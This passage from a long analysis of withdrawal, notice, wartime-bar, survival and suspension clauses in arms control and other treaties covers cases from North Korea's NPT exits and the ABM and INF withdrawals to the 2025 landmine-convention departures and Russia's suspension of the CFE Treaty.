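Other governments tried to change the test. Egypt objected to giving parties absolute discretion and proposed allowing withdrawal only over violations or a third state's supply of nuclear weapons. Brazil wanted to let parties leave over circumstances that "may affect" their interests, and Nigeria proposed developments "likely to jeopardize" them. Either change would have permitted withdrawal before any harm had occurred. Brazil also opposed the notice to the Security Council because some of the Council's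 members might not be parties to the treaty, and Romania wanted to delete the statement of events. The final text kept the notice, the statement, and the requirement that events have already jeopardized a party's interests, but it let the withdrawing party decide whether they had.

### North Korea's two departures

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which let inspectors check that the country was not diverting nuclear material to weapons, entered into force in April 1992. On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the agency's demand for a special inspection of two suspected sites. On 1 April the three depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter.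 In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider.

Talks with the United States produced a joint statement on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The notice period gave the two sides time to reach a bargain, as intended, but only just. If the treaty had required 90 days' notice instead of three months, the withdrawal would have taken effect on 10 June, the day before the joint statement.

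The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. On 10 January 2003 the government declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal, in the statement reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2003). It argued that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993.

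Neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention provides for suspending a notice of withdrawal partway through. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, but the state would then naturally have to start the notice period again. North Korea's reading would let any party serve nearly the whole period, remain a member for ten years and then leave overnight. If the 1993 notice had lapsed, the earliest lawful withdrawal date was 10 April 2003. The Acronym Institute wrote that the day passed "not with a diplomatic bang but a whimper". *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, points out that the depositaries issued no statement that settled the date.

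North Korea's stated reasons concerned nuclear weapons. It complained that the United States was trying to stifle it and using the IAEA as a tool. At a United Nations press conference, its envoy said that the United States had made nuclear threats, breaking the assurances it gave North Korea in 1993 and 1994. A party threatened with nuclear attack might well invoke the clause in good faith. But North Korea had already expelled the inspectors while it was still bound to admit them, and its statement denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons "at this stage". It tested one in October 2006. The Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after that test, and North Korea has not done so.

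The other parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a party. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman avoided a ruling by keeping the country's nameplate himself. North Korea's status matters in practice because its safeguards agreement remains in force only while it is a party to the treaty. The American Society of International Law's *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* explains that a valid withdrawal would therefore also have ended the inspectors' legal rights.

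### The United States and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The United States gave Russia the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002. It did not accuse Russia of anything in its statement of reasons, which *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) reproduces. It argued that various states and non-state groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. It had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defences, which the treaty restricted.

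The United States' withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest example of how easily a state can meet the requirement that events be "extraordinary". The US notice, sent three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alluded to them but relied on the spread of missiles, a trend that had been visible for years. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, Russia could have argued that this trend was foreseeable and had not changed the treaty's obligations, but that argument had no legal effect under the withdrawal clause.

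President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, and the two countries signed a new treaty on nuclear reductions in May 2002. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, however, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement on multiple-warhead missiles that had never entered into force. The more serious consequence came later. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) reports that, according to Russian experts, their country developed new retaliatory weapons in response to American missile defence policy. They do not separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of the defences themselves, which would be hard to do.

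### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, which took effect on 2 August. It cited Russia's development of a cruise missile, the 9M729, which it had long considered a breach of the treaty. Russia rejected the charge and accused the United States of its own breach, because American missile defence sites in Europe used the same launchers as Tomahawk cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American decision.

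The treaty had a commission for compliance disputes and, in its early years, unusually intrusive inspections. Neither resolved the dispute, and most of the inspection arrangements had expired long before the dispute peaked. A breach of this kind could also have been grounds for termination under general treaty law. Under the withdrawal clause, however, the United States needed only to decide that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, without having to prove that the breach was material.

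Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had prohibited. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025, its foreign ministry announced that it no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The moratorium had no inspections and no notice period, so Russia could end it with a statement.

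### Open Skies, where no condition applied

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Its exit clause, Article XV, does not mention extraordinary events or supreme interests, although people often list the American withdrawal with the other three. A party needs only to give six months' notice, after which the depositaries must convene a conference to consider the effect of the withdrawal on the treaty.

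The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. The treaty did not require it to give reasons, but it complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia. Germany, France and other European parties shared some of these complaints but regretted the decision and stayed in the treaty. Russia wanted assurances that the remaining parties would not pass their images to Washington. It did not get them and left in December 2021. Fella and colleagues describe the treaty as effectively defunct.

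The Open Skies Treaty is a rough comparison because it set no condition for withdrawal. When the United States left, it still gave reasons much like those it had given for leaving the INF Treaty and waited the same six months. One case cannot prove that the extraordinary-events language makes no difference, and the language may have discouraged some governments from withdrawing. But there is little sign that it hindered those that did decide to leave.

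### Who decides whether the events are extraordinary

Lawyers agree that the departing party makes the first judgement, but not on whether anyone may review it. On the widest reading, the clause leaves the matter entirely to that party. The text and the drafting history both support this reading. Nielsen and Simpson report that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union thought it desirable to define the events in advance.

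Others accept that the party decides for itself but say it must do so in good faith. The lawyer Anthony Aust, whom Nielsen and Simpson cite, argued that because a party must state the events, it must have grounds for its decision. On this view, a government could not cite a trade dispute or events it knew to be invented. The depositaries took a similar view in 1993 when they questioned whether North Korea's reasons fitted the clause. They would have had no basis for doing so if a party's own judgment were final.

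Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge the grounds for leaving the NPT, but may not veto the withdrawal. Separately, the UN Charter lets the Council order sanctions or other measures when it finds a threat to peace. It can do so whether or not a state belongs to the treaty, so a lawful withdrawal gives no protection from such measures. Each of the five permanent members, all nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, can veto them.

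Governments sometimes declare in advance what they would consider an extraordinary event. After negotiating New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, Russia declared that a threatening build-up of US missile defences would count as one. The US secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, replied that such unilateral statements did not change anyone's legal obligations. She was right, but the declaration did not need legal force if Russia was entitled to decide for itself what counted as extraordinary. Through the declaration, Russia warned the United States what might end the treaty and made any later withdrawal on this ground harder to dismiss as a pretext.

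### Attempts to make leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty harder

North Korea exposed a weakness in the NPT's withdrawal clause. The drafters had imagined a law-abiding state leaving because others had cheated or an outsider had armed itself. They gave little thought to a member that might acquire nuclear technology under the treaty, break its rules and then withdraw. After 2003 the European Union and several governments proposed three remedies.

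- The Security Council would meet promptly to examine any notice of withdrawal and the reasons for it.
- A departing state would have to return the nuclear material and equipment that others had supplied for peaceful use, or stop using them.
- The state would remain responsible for violations it had committed as a party.

The last of these restates general treaty law. Security Council resolution 1887 of September 2009 included all three, but in cautious terms. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It only encouraged exporting states to demand, in their supply contracts, the right to take back what they had supplied. Such a right is also useless where a state has built its own facilities, as North Korea had with the reactor that produced its plutonium.

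Turning these ideas into treaty obligations has proved much harder. An amendment to the NPT needs the approval of a majority of its parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. The alternative is to agree on an interpretation at one of the review conferences, which are held every five years and work by consensus. Many non-aligned states have objected that the proposals would alter a sovereign right, and have asked why states without nuclear weapons should accept further restrictions while the nuclear powers have not disarmed. The review text of the 2010 conference recorded that "many" states supported continuing responsibility, a wording that in diplomatic drafting means some states did not support it.

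Part of the objection dates from the original negotiations, when Brazil questioned the Security Council's role. This part has some merit, because how strict a Council review was would depend on which permanent member was the withdrawing state's ally, and states without such an ally would be constrained most. The proposals on supplied material and past breaches, however, would leave the right to withdraw intact and only reduce the benefit of using it, so they would impose less on the non-aligned states than the label "restricting withdrawal" suggests.

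### Iran's threats to leave

Iran has threatened to use the clause. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, and Iran's foreign ministry said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. Iran instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA and remained a party to the treaty.

The threat returned with the war of 2026. On 28 March the lawmaker Malek Shariati announced a fast-track bill to leave the treaty, repeal the law implementing the 2015 nuclear deal and support a new arrangement with friendly states on peaceful nuclear technology. He cited the withdrawal clause, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Parliament had not met since the American and Israeli strikes began, Iran International reported in *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Two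 days later another lawmaker predicted strong support for the bill and said it could pass soon, according to Iran International's *Iran lawmaker says NPT exit bill could pass soon* (2026).

By September Iranian lawmakers were again submitting a bill to withdraw from the NPT. The IAEA's board had just voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, with 23 members in favour and Russia, China and Niger against. Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Iran, reported in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that the proposal needed the speaker's approval before parliament could debate it. The secretary of Iran's security council said the country still did not seek nuclear weapons but might leave the treaty in response to military and political threats. On 29 September the deputy speaker said parliament would consider withdrawal, according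 to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In mid-November Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quoted another senior lawmaker in favour.

These reports describe bills and speeches but no formal notice of withdrawal. If parliament passed a bill, the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian legislation, would still have to approve it. The government would then have to notify every other party and the Security Council three months before withdrawing.

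If Iran gives notice, it will have a better claim under the clause than North Korea had. Attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards clearly concern the treaty's subject matter, and Rusk had mentioned wars as a possible ground. Iran's opponents will reply that it had breached its safeguards obligations and wants to escape inspection. Both claims could be true. The clause requires only that the withdrawing party decide that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. Its past breaches would remain a separate matter for the Security Council.

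For now, Iran may gain more from threatening to leave than from leaving. While it remains a party, other governments have a reason to offer it something for staying. Once it gives notice, it loses much of that leverage and makes it easier for its enemies to argue that it intends to build a bomb. This may explain why lawmakers have revived the idea of withdrawal so often without carrying it out, though divisions within the government would also explain it.

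### The irreversibility paradox

The main argument that easy exit undermines disarmament is that a party may need years to replace the weapons it destroys, while its rival can leave the treaty in three or six months. States will disarm less, or secretly keep the means to rearm, if they expect the other side's promise to be temporary. Rodgers and Williams call the resulting conflict the irreversibility paradox. States want their rivals' restraint to last, but few will sign an agreement they cannot leave when conditions change.

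The usual reply is that legislatures would not ratify a treaty without an exit. Harriman's instructions in 1963 support this, as does the history of the INF Treaty. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, urged President Ronald Reagan to insist on an extraordinary-events clause in that treaty. He feared that the missiles it would remove might one day be needed to counter Soviet superiority in tanks.

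But this evidence comes from one legislature. Hailsham expected no such difficulty in London, and Gromyko accepted the clause as a favour to the Americans. The American record also shows that a Senate can want an exit and still reject one that is too easy to use. Ball objected that the Soviet draft would let the other side leave for any reason. The clause also does not guarantee approval. In 1999 the Senate rejected the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, even though the treaty contains the clause. President Bill Clinton had issued a statement in 1995, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, connecting the clause to the safety and reliability of American warheads.

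Rodgers and Williams make the bolder claim that flexible agreements last longer, but their six cases support it only weakly. They count only the Biological Weapons Convention as still in force and working relatively well, and the Soviet Union violated it for years with a large secret weapons programme. The pledges on short-range nuclear weapons that the American and Soviet presidents made in 1991, without a treaty or inspections, are among the most flexible arrangements they examine. Both sides observed these pledges for a long time, but the United States now considers Russia's forces inconsistent with them. Nearly every arms control treaty also contains the same withdrawal clause, so the clause cannot explain why some survived longer than others.

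The arms control researcher Pavel Podvig told them in one of their own interviews that limits on plutonium had held because neither side needed more, which suggests a different explanation. If he is right, a withdrawal clause may help a treaty through the Senate, but how long the treaty lasts depends mainly on whether its parties still want what it forbids.

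## Notice periods, wartime bars and duties that outlast withdrawal

Most arms control treaties require a government that wants to leave to state a reason and wait three or six months. Some other treaties allow withdrawal but make it slower or more burdensome. The Paris Agreement on climate change can delay a departure for years. The 1997 landmine convention prevents a state from leaving while it is at war. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which protects foreign investors in energy, binds a state to some of its duties for 20 years after it leaves. The table compares the exit rules of these three treaties with those of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

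| Treaty | When a party may give notice | Notice period | Further restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | Three years after the agreement enters into force for it | One year | None |
| Landmine convention, Article 20 | At any time | Six months | No exit until the end of any armed conflict in which it is engaged |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition treaty, Article 17 | When extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests | Twelve months | No exit until the end of any armed conflict to which it is a party |
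| Energy Charter Treaty, Article 47 | Five years after the treaty enters into force for it | One year | Existing investments keep their protection for 20 more years |

### Two American exits from the Paris Agreement

On 1 June 2017 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement's exit rules, the United States could not give notice until 4 November 2019, three years after the agreement entered into force, and could not leave until a year after that. Its exit took effect the day after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden won the election and rejoined the agreement soon after taking office. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) notes that the United States was out for only 107 days and concludes that the exit rules essentially muted the effect of the withdrawal.

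The United States remained a party to the Paris Agreement during the long wait to withdraw, but Trump said in the speech announcing the withdrawal that the country would immediately stop implementing the agreement, including its emissions target and its payments to the Green Climate Fund. The agreement lets each party set its own target and does not legally oblige it to reach that target, so the wait did little to hold American policy in place. It did keep the country in the negotiations, and it gave American voters a chance to reverse the withdrawal soon after it took effect.

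The same article had much less effect on the second US withdrawal. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the depositary received the notice a week later, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. The three-year waiting period had already passed, because the United States had rejoined in February 2021. The second withdrawal took about twelve months from announcement to exit, compared with 41 for the first, and no presidential election fell within that time. Unless the present administration changes its mind, the United States will stay out until at least January 2029, when the next president takes office.

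A waiting period therefore protects a treaty mainly in its early years. Even then, states could get around the Paris Agreement's waiting period, because under Article 28 a state that leaves the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 UN climate convention, also leaves the Paris Agreement. The convention's waiting period had expired for the United States in the 1990s, so in 2017 Trump could have left both with one year's notice, but he chose the slower route. Negotiators who attach a new agreement to an old treaty need to check the old treaty's exit clause as well.

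Huikuri and Shim measure such delays by counting the years a treaty would stay in force if a party gave notice the day after ratifying it. The Paris Agreement would stay in force for four years. They also coded 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, under which two states protect each other's investors. These range from treaties that either state can end at any time to treaties that last for decades. Some allow notice only during a short window and renew automatically if a state misses it.

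The length of the commitment depends partly on how much the negotiators trust the other side. Huikuri and Shim found that democracies whose companies invest abroad agreed to longer commitments when the country receiving the investment was less democratic, which they argue made it more likely to break its word. They could not detect this pattern when the investing country was an autocracy. Investing countries also have a reason not to demand the longest possible term, because it binds them too. Germany, long a major foreign investor, faced a costly claim over its decision to phase out nuclear power.

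### Five departures from the landmine convention

The landmine convention prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines. A party that wants to leave must fully explain its reasons, but it need not cite extraordinary events. Withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the party is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, contain a similar rule. Without such rules, a state could drop its humanitarian duties once fighting started, when they are most needed.

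No state left the Ottawa landmine convention until 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June of that year and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

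All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and has never joined the convention. The most detailed legal study of their decision is Pihlak's Estonian master's thesis, *Relvastuskontrollilepingutest lahkumine rahvusvahelises õiguses* (*Withdrawal from Arms Control Treaties in International Law*, 2026). Pihlak argues that small states on Russia's border have little territory to retreat into and cannot count on deliveries once a war begins, so they need their weapons in place beforehand. The Baltic states have promised not to use mines in peacetime, and the published plans for their border defences mark minefields as "wartime only", but the promise is political and not legally binding.

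Pihlak doubts that the five withdrew only out of military need. The war in Ukraine had been going on for years when they gave notice, and leaving a nearly universal treaty together was a good way to draw attention to Russian aggression when distant governments were tiring of the subject. Lithuania also wanted to show a potential attacker that an invasion would be painful.

Other parties objected to the withdrawals at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. Some delegations acknowledged the five states' security concerns, while others said mines had no military value that could justify the harm to people. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, said this wording was too weak. The demining charity MAG asked the departing states to keep observing the convention's norms after they left.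 That looks unlikely, since Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

Nobody has shown that the withdrawals were unlawful, and the states seem to have observed the notice period. Lithuania's defence ministry said it would start formal talks on buying or making mines only after the withdrawal took effect, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Pihlak sees the five states' care in following the withdrawal clause as evidence that the law still works, and thinks withdrawing openly is better than breaching the treaty in the middle of a war.

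### Whether the wartime bar drove them out early

The bar has a drawback that is hard to avoid given its purpose. A party that expects a war must give notice at least six months before it starts, without knowing when that will be. If it waits too long, it cannot lawfully leave until the war ends. Ukraine, which joined in 2005, could not withdraw during its war with Russia, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. Russia was never bound by the convention, which therefore restrained only the side under attack.

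A wartime bar can make a careful government leave a convention sooner. Suppose that membership is worth 1 a year to the government in peacetime. If the country is attacked, it loses 20 by going without mines for the first six months, or 100 by going without them for the whole war. Without a bar, the government can wait and give notice on the day of the attack. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk of attack is below 5 percent, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. With the bar, it could lose 100 by waiting, so it should leave once the risk passes 1 percent. A government that put the risk at 3 percent would therefore leave only if the convention had the bar.

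The real effect was probably smaller. The convention also prohibits stockpiling and production, so a state that waited for an attack before giving notice would still have no mines when its six months were over. If the harm from that delay were 80 instead of 20, the state would leave at a risk of 1.25 percent without the bar and only slightly lower, at 1 percent, with it. The five governments also stayed for more than three years after the invasion of Ukraine, a long time if they feared being trapped. The bar may have strengthened the case for leaving, but the ban on preparing mines in peacetime could have led to the same five exits without it.

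An exit clause works best as insurance if leaving is easier after a genuine shock than at other times. The wartime bar has the opposite effect, since a state can leave the landmine convention fairly easily in peacetime but not during a war. This makes sense for a humanitarian treaty, whose main beneficiaries are civilians, but it is harder to defend in a treaty that each government accepts for its own security.

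The nuclear weapons prohibition treaty is even stricter. Its notice period is twice as long, and it uses the NPT's extraordinary-events wording, which refers to harm that has already occurred. Pihlak finds that neither the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty nor North Korea's from the NPT supports leaving as a precaution. A party to the prohibition treaty would therefore have to wait until the danger was grave, yet give notice a year before it turned into war, which few governments could time. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, so the clause has not yet restrained one.

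### The Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year tail

Survival clauses address a form of opportunism that notice periods cannot prevent. A government can attract a foreign company by promising to treat it fairly, wait until it has built a power station, and then withdraw the promise. The company cannot move the power station, and a year's notice would not help it much because it expects to take decades to earn its money back.

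Under the Energy Charter Treaty, a state's membership ends a year after it gives notice. Only investments made before that date keep the treaty's protection, which lasts another twenty years and includes the investor's right to take the state to arbitration. Such survival clauses are common in investment treaties, though most last less than twenty years. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2020) reports that, of the treaties the UN's trade and development body had mapped, 56 percent had a ten-year survival clause and 20 percent a fifteen-year one.

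Italy left the treaty on 1 January 2016 but still faced a claim because of the clause. Rockhopper, a British oil company, had acquired an offshore field in the Adriatic in 2014 and was waiting for permission to produce. Italy had just restored a ban on drilling near the coast, and later that January it refused the permit. Rockhopper filed a claim in 2017, and in August 2022 a tribunal awarded it about €190 million. Without the survival clause, the company could not have relied on the treaty, because Italy refused the permit after leaving.

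In June 2025 a review committee annulled the award for reasons concerning one of the arbitrators. This should not reassure states leaving the treaty much, because the decision did not depend on the survival clause and either side may take the dispute to a new tribunal. Italy can still face claims until 2036 over investments made before its withdrawal took effect.

### Attempts to cut the tail off

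States that agreed to a survival clause can also agree to remove it. *Breaking Free* (Mehranvar, Brauch and colleagues, 2024) advises governments that want to end an investment treaty to combine termination with an agreement that neutralises the clause. DLA Piper's *The Power of Sunset Clauses Put to the Test* reports that 23 members of the European Union signed such an agreement on 5 May 2020, covering nearly 130 treaties among themselves. Some lawyers object that the protection belongs to the investors, who relied on it when they invested, and that governments cannot take it away afterwards.

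The Energy Charter Treaty is harder to deal with because it has dozens of parties, some of which want to keep it. The European Parliament's *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law* (2022) examines several routes, including a shorter survival period, a new energy treaty to replace the old one and, as a last resort, a change that applies only among EU members. In June 2024 the EU and 26 of its 27 members took the last of these routes, declaring that the survival clause could not support claims by an investor from one member state against another. The declaration does not bind other parties, so a Japanese or Swiss company that invested in an EU state before it withdrew is still protected for twenty years after the withdrawal.

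The clause is therefore easiest to remove when both sides no longer want it. It still binds a state that withdraws alone against its partners' wishes, as the drafters intended.

### When the departing state gains from the tail

Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, found that states were more likely to end a bilateral investment treaty alone when its survival clause was longer. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if long clauses deterred states by making it harder to leave. The study covers 473 treaties involving 112 countries over 50 years. In 160 of them, about a third, one state ended the treaty alone, which starts the survival period. In the simplest model, each extra year in the clause raises the odds of this by about 9 percent, so the odds for a treaty with a ten-year clause are roughly 2.4 times those for one with no clause.

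Wu explains many of these exits as a bargaining move. After a termination, existing investors keep their protection but new ones have none. The host country can then offer to restore protection in a new treaty, on better terms for itself. Indonesia did something like this to Singapore, its largest foreign investor at the time. In 2015 it announced that it would let their investment treaty end the following June. Singapore's trade ministry reassured companies that their existing investments were safe until June 2026, while its prime minister stressed how much investors needed a treaty. The two governments signed a new one in 2018, with eight years of the old protection still to run.

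UNCTAD (2013), the UN trade and development body, noted that a government may give notice of termination to try to bring the other government back to negotiations. Huikuri, in *Strategic Exit from International Investment Treaties*, describes this tactic as attractive to weaker states that cannot get a renegotiation by asking for one.

The link to the *length* of the survival period is much less secure. The regressions use only 189 to 212 observations, and the result from the simplest model is barely significant. They also compare ending a treaty alone with replacing it or ending it jointly, so they are better evidence of how states end treaties than of whether a long clause deters them from ending one. Wu reports that the effect was strongest where the economy receiving the investment was shrinking, but that interaction is not statistically significant in any model.

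A version of the paper from the following month also weakens the explanation. In it, Wu acknowledges that the length of the clause does not determine how long new investors go without protection, which depends on when the two governments sign a new treaty. Wu also finds that countries with an improving business reputation are more likely to leave, but writes in the abstract that the effect appears where survival clauses are long and in the introduction that it is strongest where they are short.

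Another possible, simpler explanation for the original pattern is that investing countries insisted on long survival clauses with the partners they trusted least, much as Huikuri and Shim found for the length of the commitment. If those partners later left more often, the clauses would reflect the risk of exit rather than cause it. Wu's study is therefore weak evidence that a long survival clause encourages exit. But the Indonesian case shows that a survival clause can make exit easier to use as a threat, because the departing state can frighten future investors without driving out existing ones.

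### What each device would do between rivals

A notice period gives the other parties time to respond to a state's withdrawal. Between military or technological rivals, it is also awkward, because the departing state still attends meetings, receives reports and may inspect the others. It can use the same months to prepare for when the treaty no longer binds it. If the treaty limits only the final act, such as a large AI training run, a longer notice period may give the departing state more time to build the necessary data centres.

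A wartime bar on withdrawal keeps a rule in force during the emergency the parties wrote it for. But if a party leaves early because it fears being trapped, its neighbours may see the departure as preparation for war. The bar is therefore most useful where the treaty also allows adequate defensive preparation in peacetime, so that staying is not more dangerous than leaving.

A survival clause stops a government from escaping its duties by withdrawing when it suits, but it also binds later governments to policies they may have won office by opposing. The Energy Charter Treaty can hold states to such a commitment because private investors with money at stake can bring claims without help from their own governments. A treaty limiting weapons or AI has no obvious equivalent. The remaining parties would have to enforce the surviving duties themselves, without the cooperation of the rival that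 had left.

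## Suspending a treaty without leaving it

A state in an emergency may want temporary relief from a treaty without leaving it. Human rights and trade treaties often let a party suspend some of its obligations under stated conditions. The main arms control treaties let a party leave but have no provision for suspension. Russia, Ukraine and the members of NATO have suspended such treaties anyway, relying on general international law or on arguments that other parties rejected.

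### Two written clauses

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a party suspend some of its duties during a public emergency, which lawyers call derogation. If imports are injuring a party's producers, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, lets that party raise a trade barrier it had promised to keep low.

| Feature | Covenant, Article 4 | GATT, Article XIX |
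|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency that threatens the life of the nation | Unforeseen developments and a rise in imports that causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers |
| Declaration and notice | The state proclaims the emergency, then immediately tells the other parties which provisions it is suspending and why | The state gives written notice and consults the exporting countries, normally before it acts |
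| Extent | Only what the situation strictly requires, and without discrimination on grounds such as race or religion | Only the product concerned, and only as far as needed to prevent or repair the injury |
| Duties that continue | The right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, and several others | Duties on all other products |
| Duration | As long as the emergency requires; the state reports the end | As long as necessary; since 1995, four years, extendable to eight |
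| Price | None | Compensation, or retaliation of equivalent value |

The covenant's test of strict necessity limits how far a government can suspend its obligations. A government facing riots in one city could impose a curfew there but would have trouble justifying censorship across the country. It could not suspend the ban on torture in any emergency. It must also name the provisions it is suspending and give its reasons, so the other parties and the Human Rights Committee have a specific claim to examine.

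The GATT clause also penalizes the country that uses it. Suppose a country raises its tariff on steel and a trading partner loses sales worth $100 million a year. The country can offer lower tariffs on other goods of about the same value. If the two cannot agree, the partner may take back concessions that are "substantially equivalent", for instance by raising its own tariff on the first country's fruit. Rosendorff and Milner recommended this kind of penalty.

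### How governments have used them

Parties invoked the GATT clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation did not work as intended. Helfer reports that they became rarer as safeguards became more common, and in the end played only a trivial role. Governments came to rely instead on requiring the invoking state to prove that it met the conditions, with a tribunal available to check. When the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002, other members of the World Trade Organization challenged them and won. The United States lifted the tariffs in December 2003, after they had protected American steelmakers for about twenty months.

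Lawyers feared that governments would use derogation from human rights treaties as an excuse for repression. Two studies that Helfer summarises, one of which he co-wrote, found that governments' behaviour varied with their political institutions. One found that the states most likely to derogate between 1976 and 2007 were stable democracies whose courts and voters could punish a government for abusing rights. These governments usually announced which rights they were suspending and for how long. Where courts were weak, governments that derogated tended to give no such details and to derogate for years. The other study found that autocracies, but not democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies, including some that the treaties never allow a state to suspend.

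Article 4 therefore seems to restrain governments mainly through their own courts and voters. Helfer concludes that such clauses appear to have the least effect where people most need them. If at least one party to a treaty between rivals had no independent courts, negotiators could not count on this restraint and would need some other check.

### What general law offers instead

The Non-Proliferation, Anti-Ballistic Missile, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces and New START treaties have no general suspension clause. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 had one, which let a party suspend most of its obligations during a war that, in its own opinion, affected its naval defence. But later arms control treaties copied the extraordinary-events clause of 1963, which provides only for withdrawal.

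A state that wants to suspend such a treaty therefore needs the consent of every party, a material breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state may also take countermeasures, withholding performance of its own duties to induce the violator to comply again. These must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Countermeasures leave the treaty in operation, so the injured state must resume performance once the violator complies.

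Suspending a treaty is milder than leaving it mainly for the state that suspends. That state may hope to keep its seat in the treaty's meetings and its claim on the other parties' performance, both of which it would lose by leaving, while giving up less in return. This weakens another argument a government might make, that a right to leave a treaty includes a right to suspend it.

### Russia and the conventional forces treaty

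The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited how many tanks, artillery pieces, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could have. Its parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment under inspection, according to Fella and colleagues. In 1999 they signed a version adapted to reflect the end of the Warsaw Pact. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova.

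President Vladimir Putin raised the possibility of suspension in April 2007, when Russia was also objecting to American plans for missile defences in Europe. In *Russia "Suspends" Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007), published the same day, the legal blog Opinio Juris asked how Russia could lawfully suspend its participation. The treaty allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events, and the other parties had not consented to a suspension.

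When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, it used the terms of the treaty's withdrawal clause. RFE/RL's *Russia Suspends Participation In Key Arms Treaty* (2007) reported that Putin's decree of 14 July cited "extraordinary circumstances" affecting the country's security. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reported that he gave the other parties 150 days to change the treaty's limits, the same notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. A deputy foreign minister said that Russia was not "closing the door".

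On 12 December 2007 Russia stopped all action under the treaty, including data exchanges and inspections, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Russia Suspends Participation in CFE Treaty* (2007). It continued to attend meetings of the treaty's consultative group. Its conditions for returning, which the Acronym Institute published, included

- compensation for the forces NATO had gained by expanding,
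- an end to the special limits on troops in Russia's border regions,
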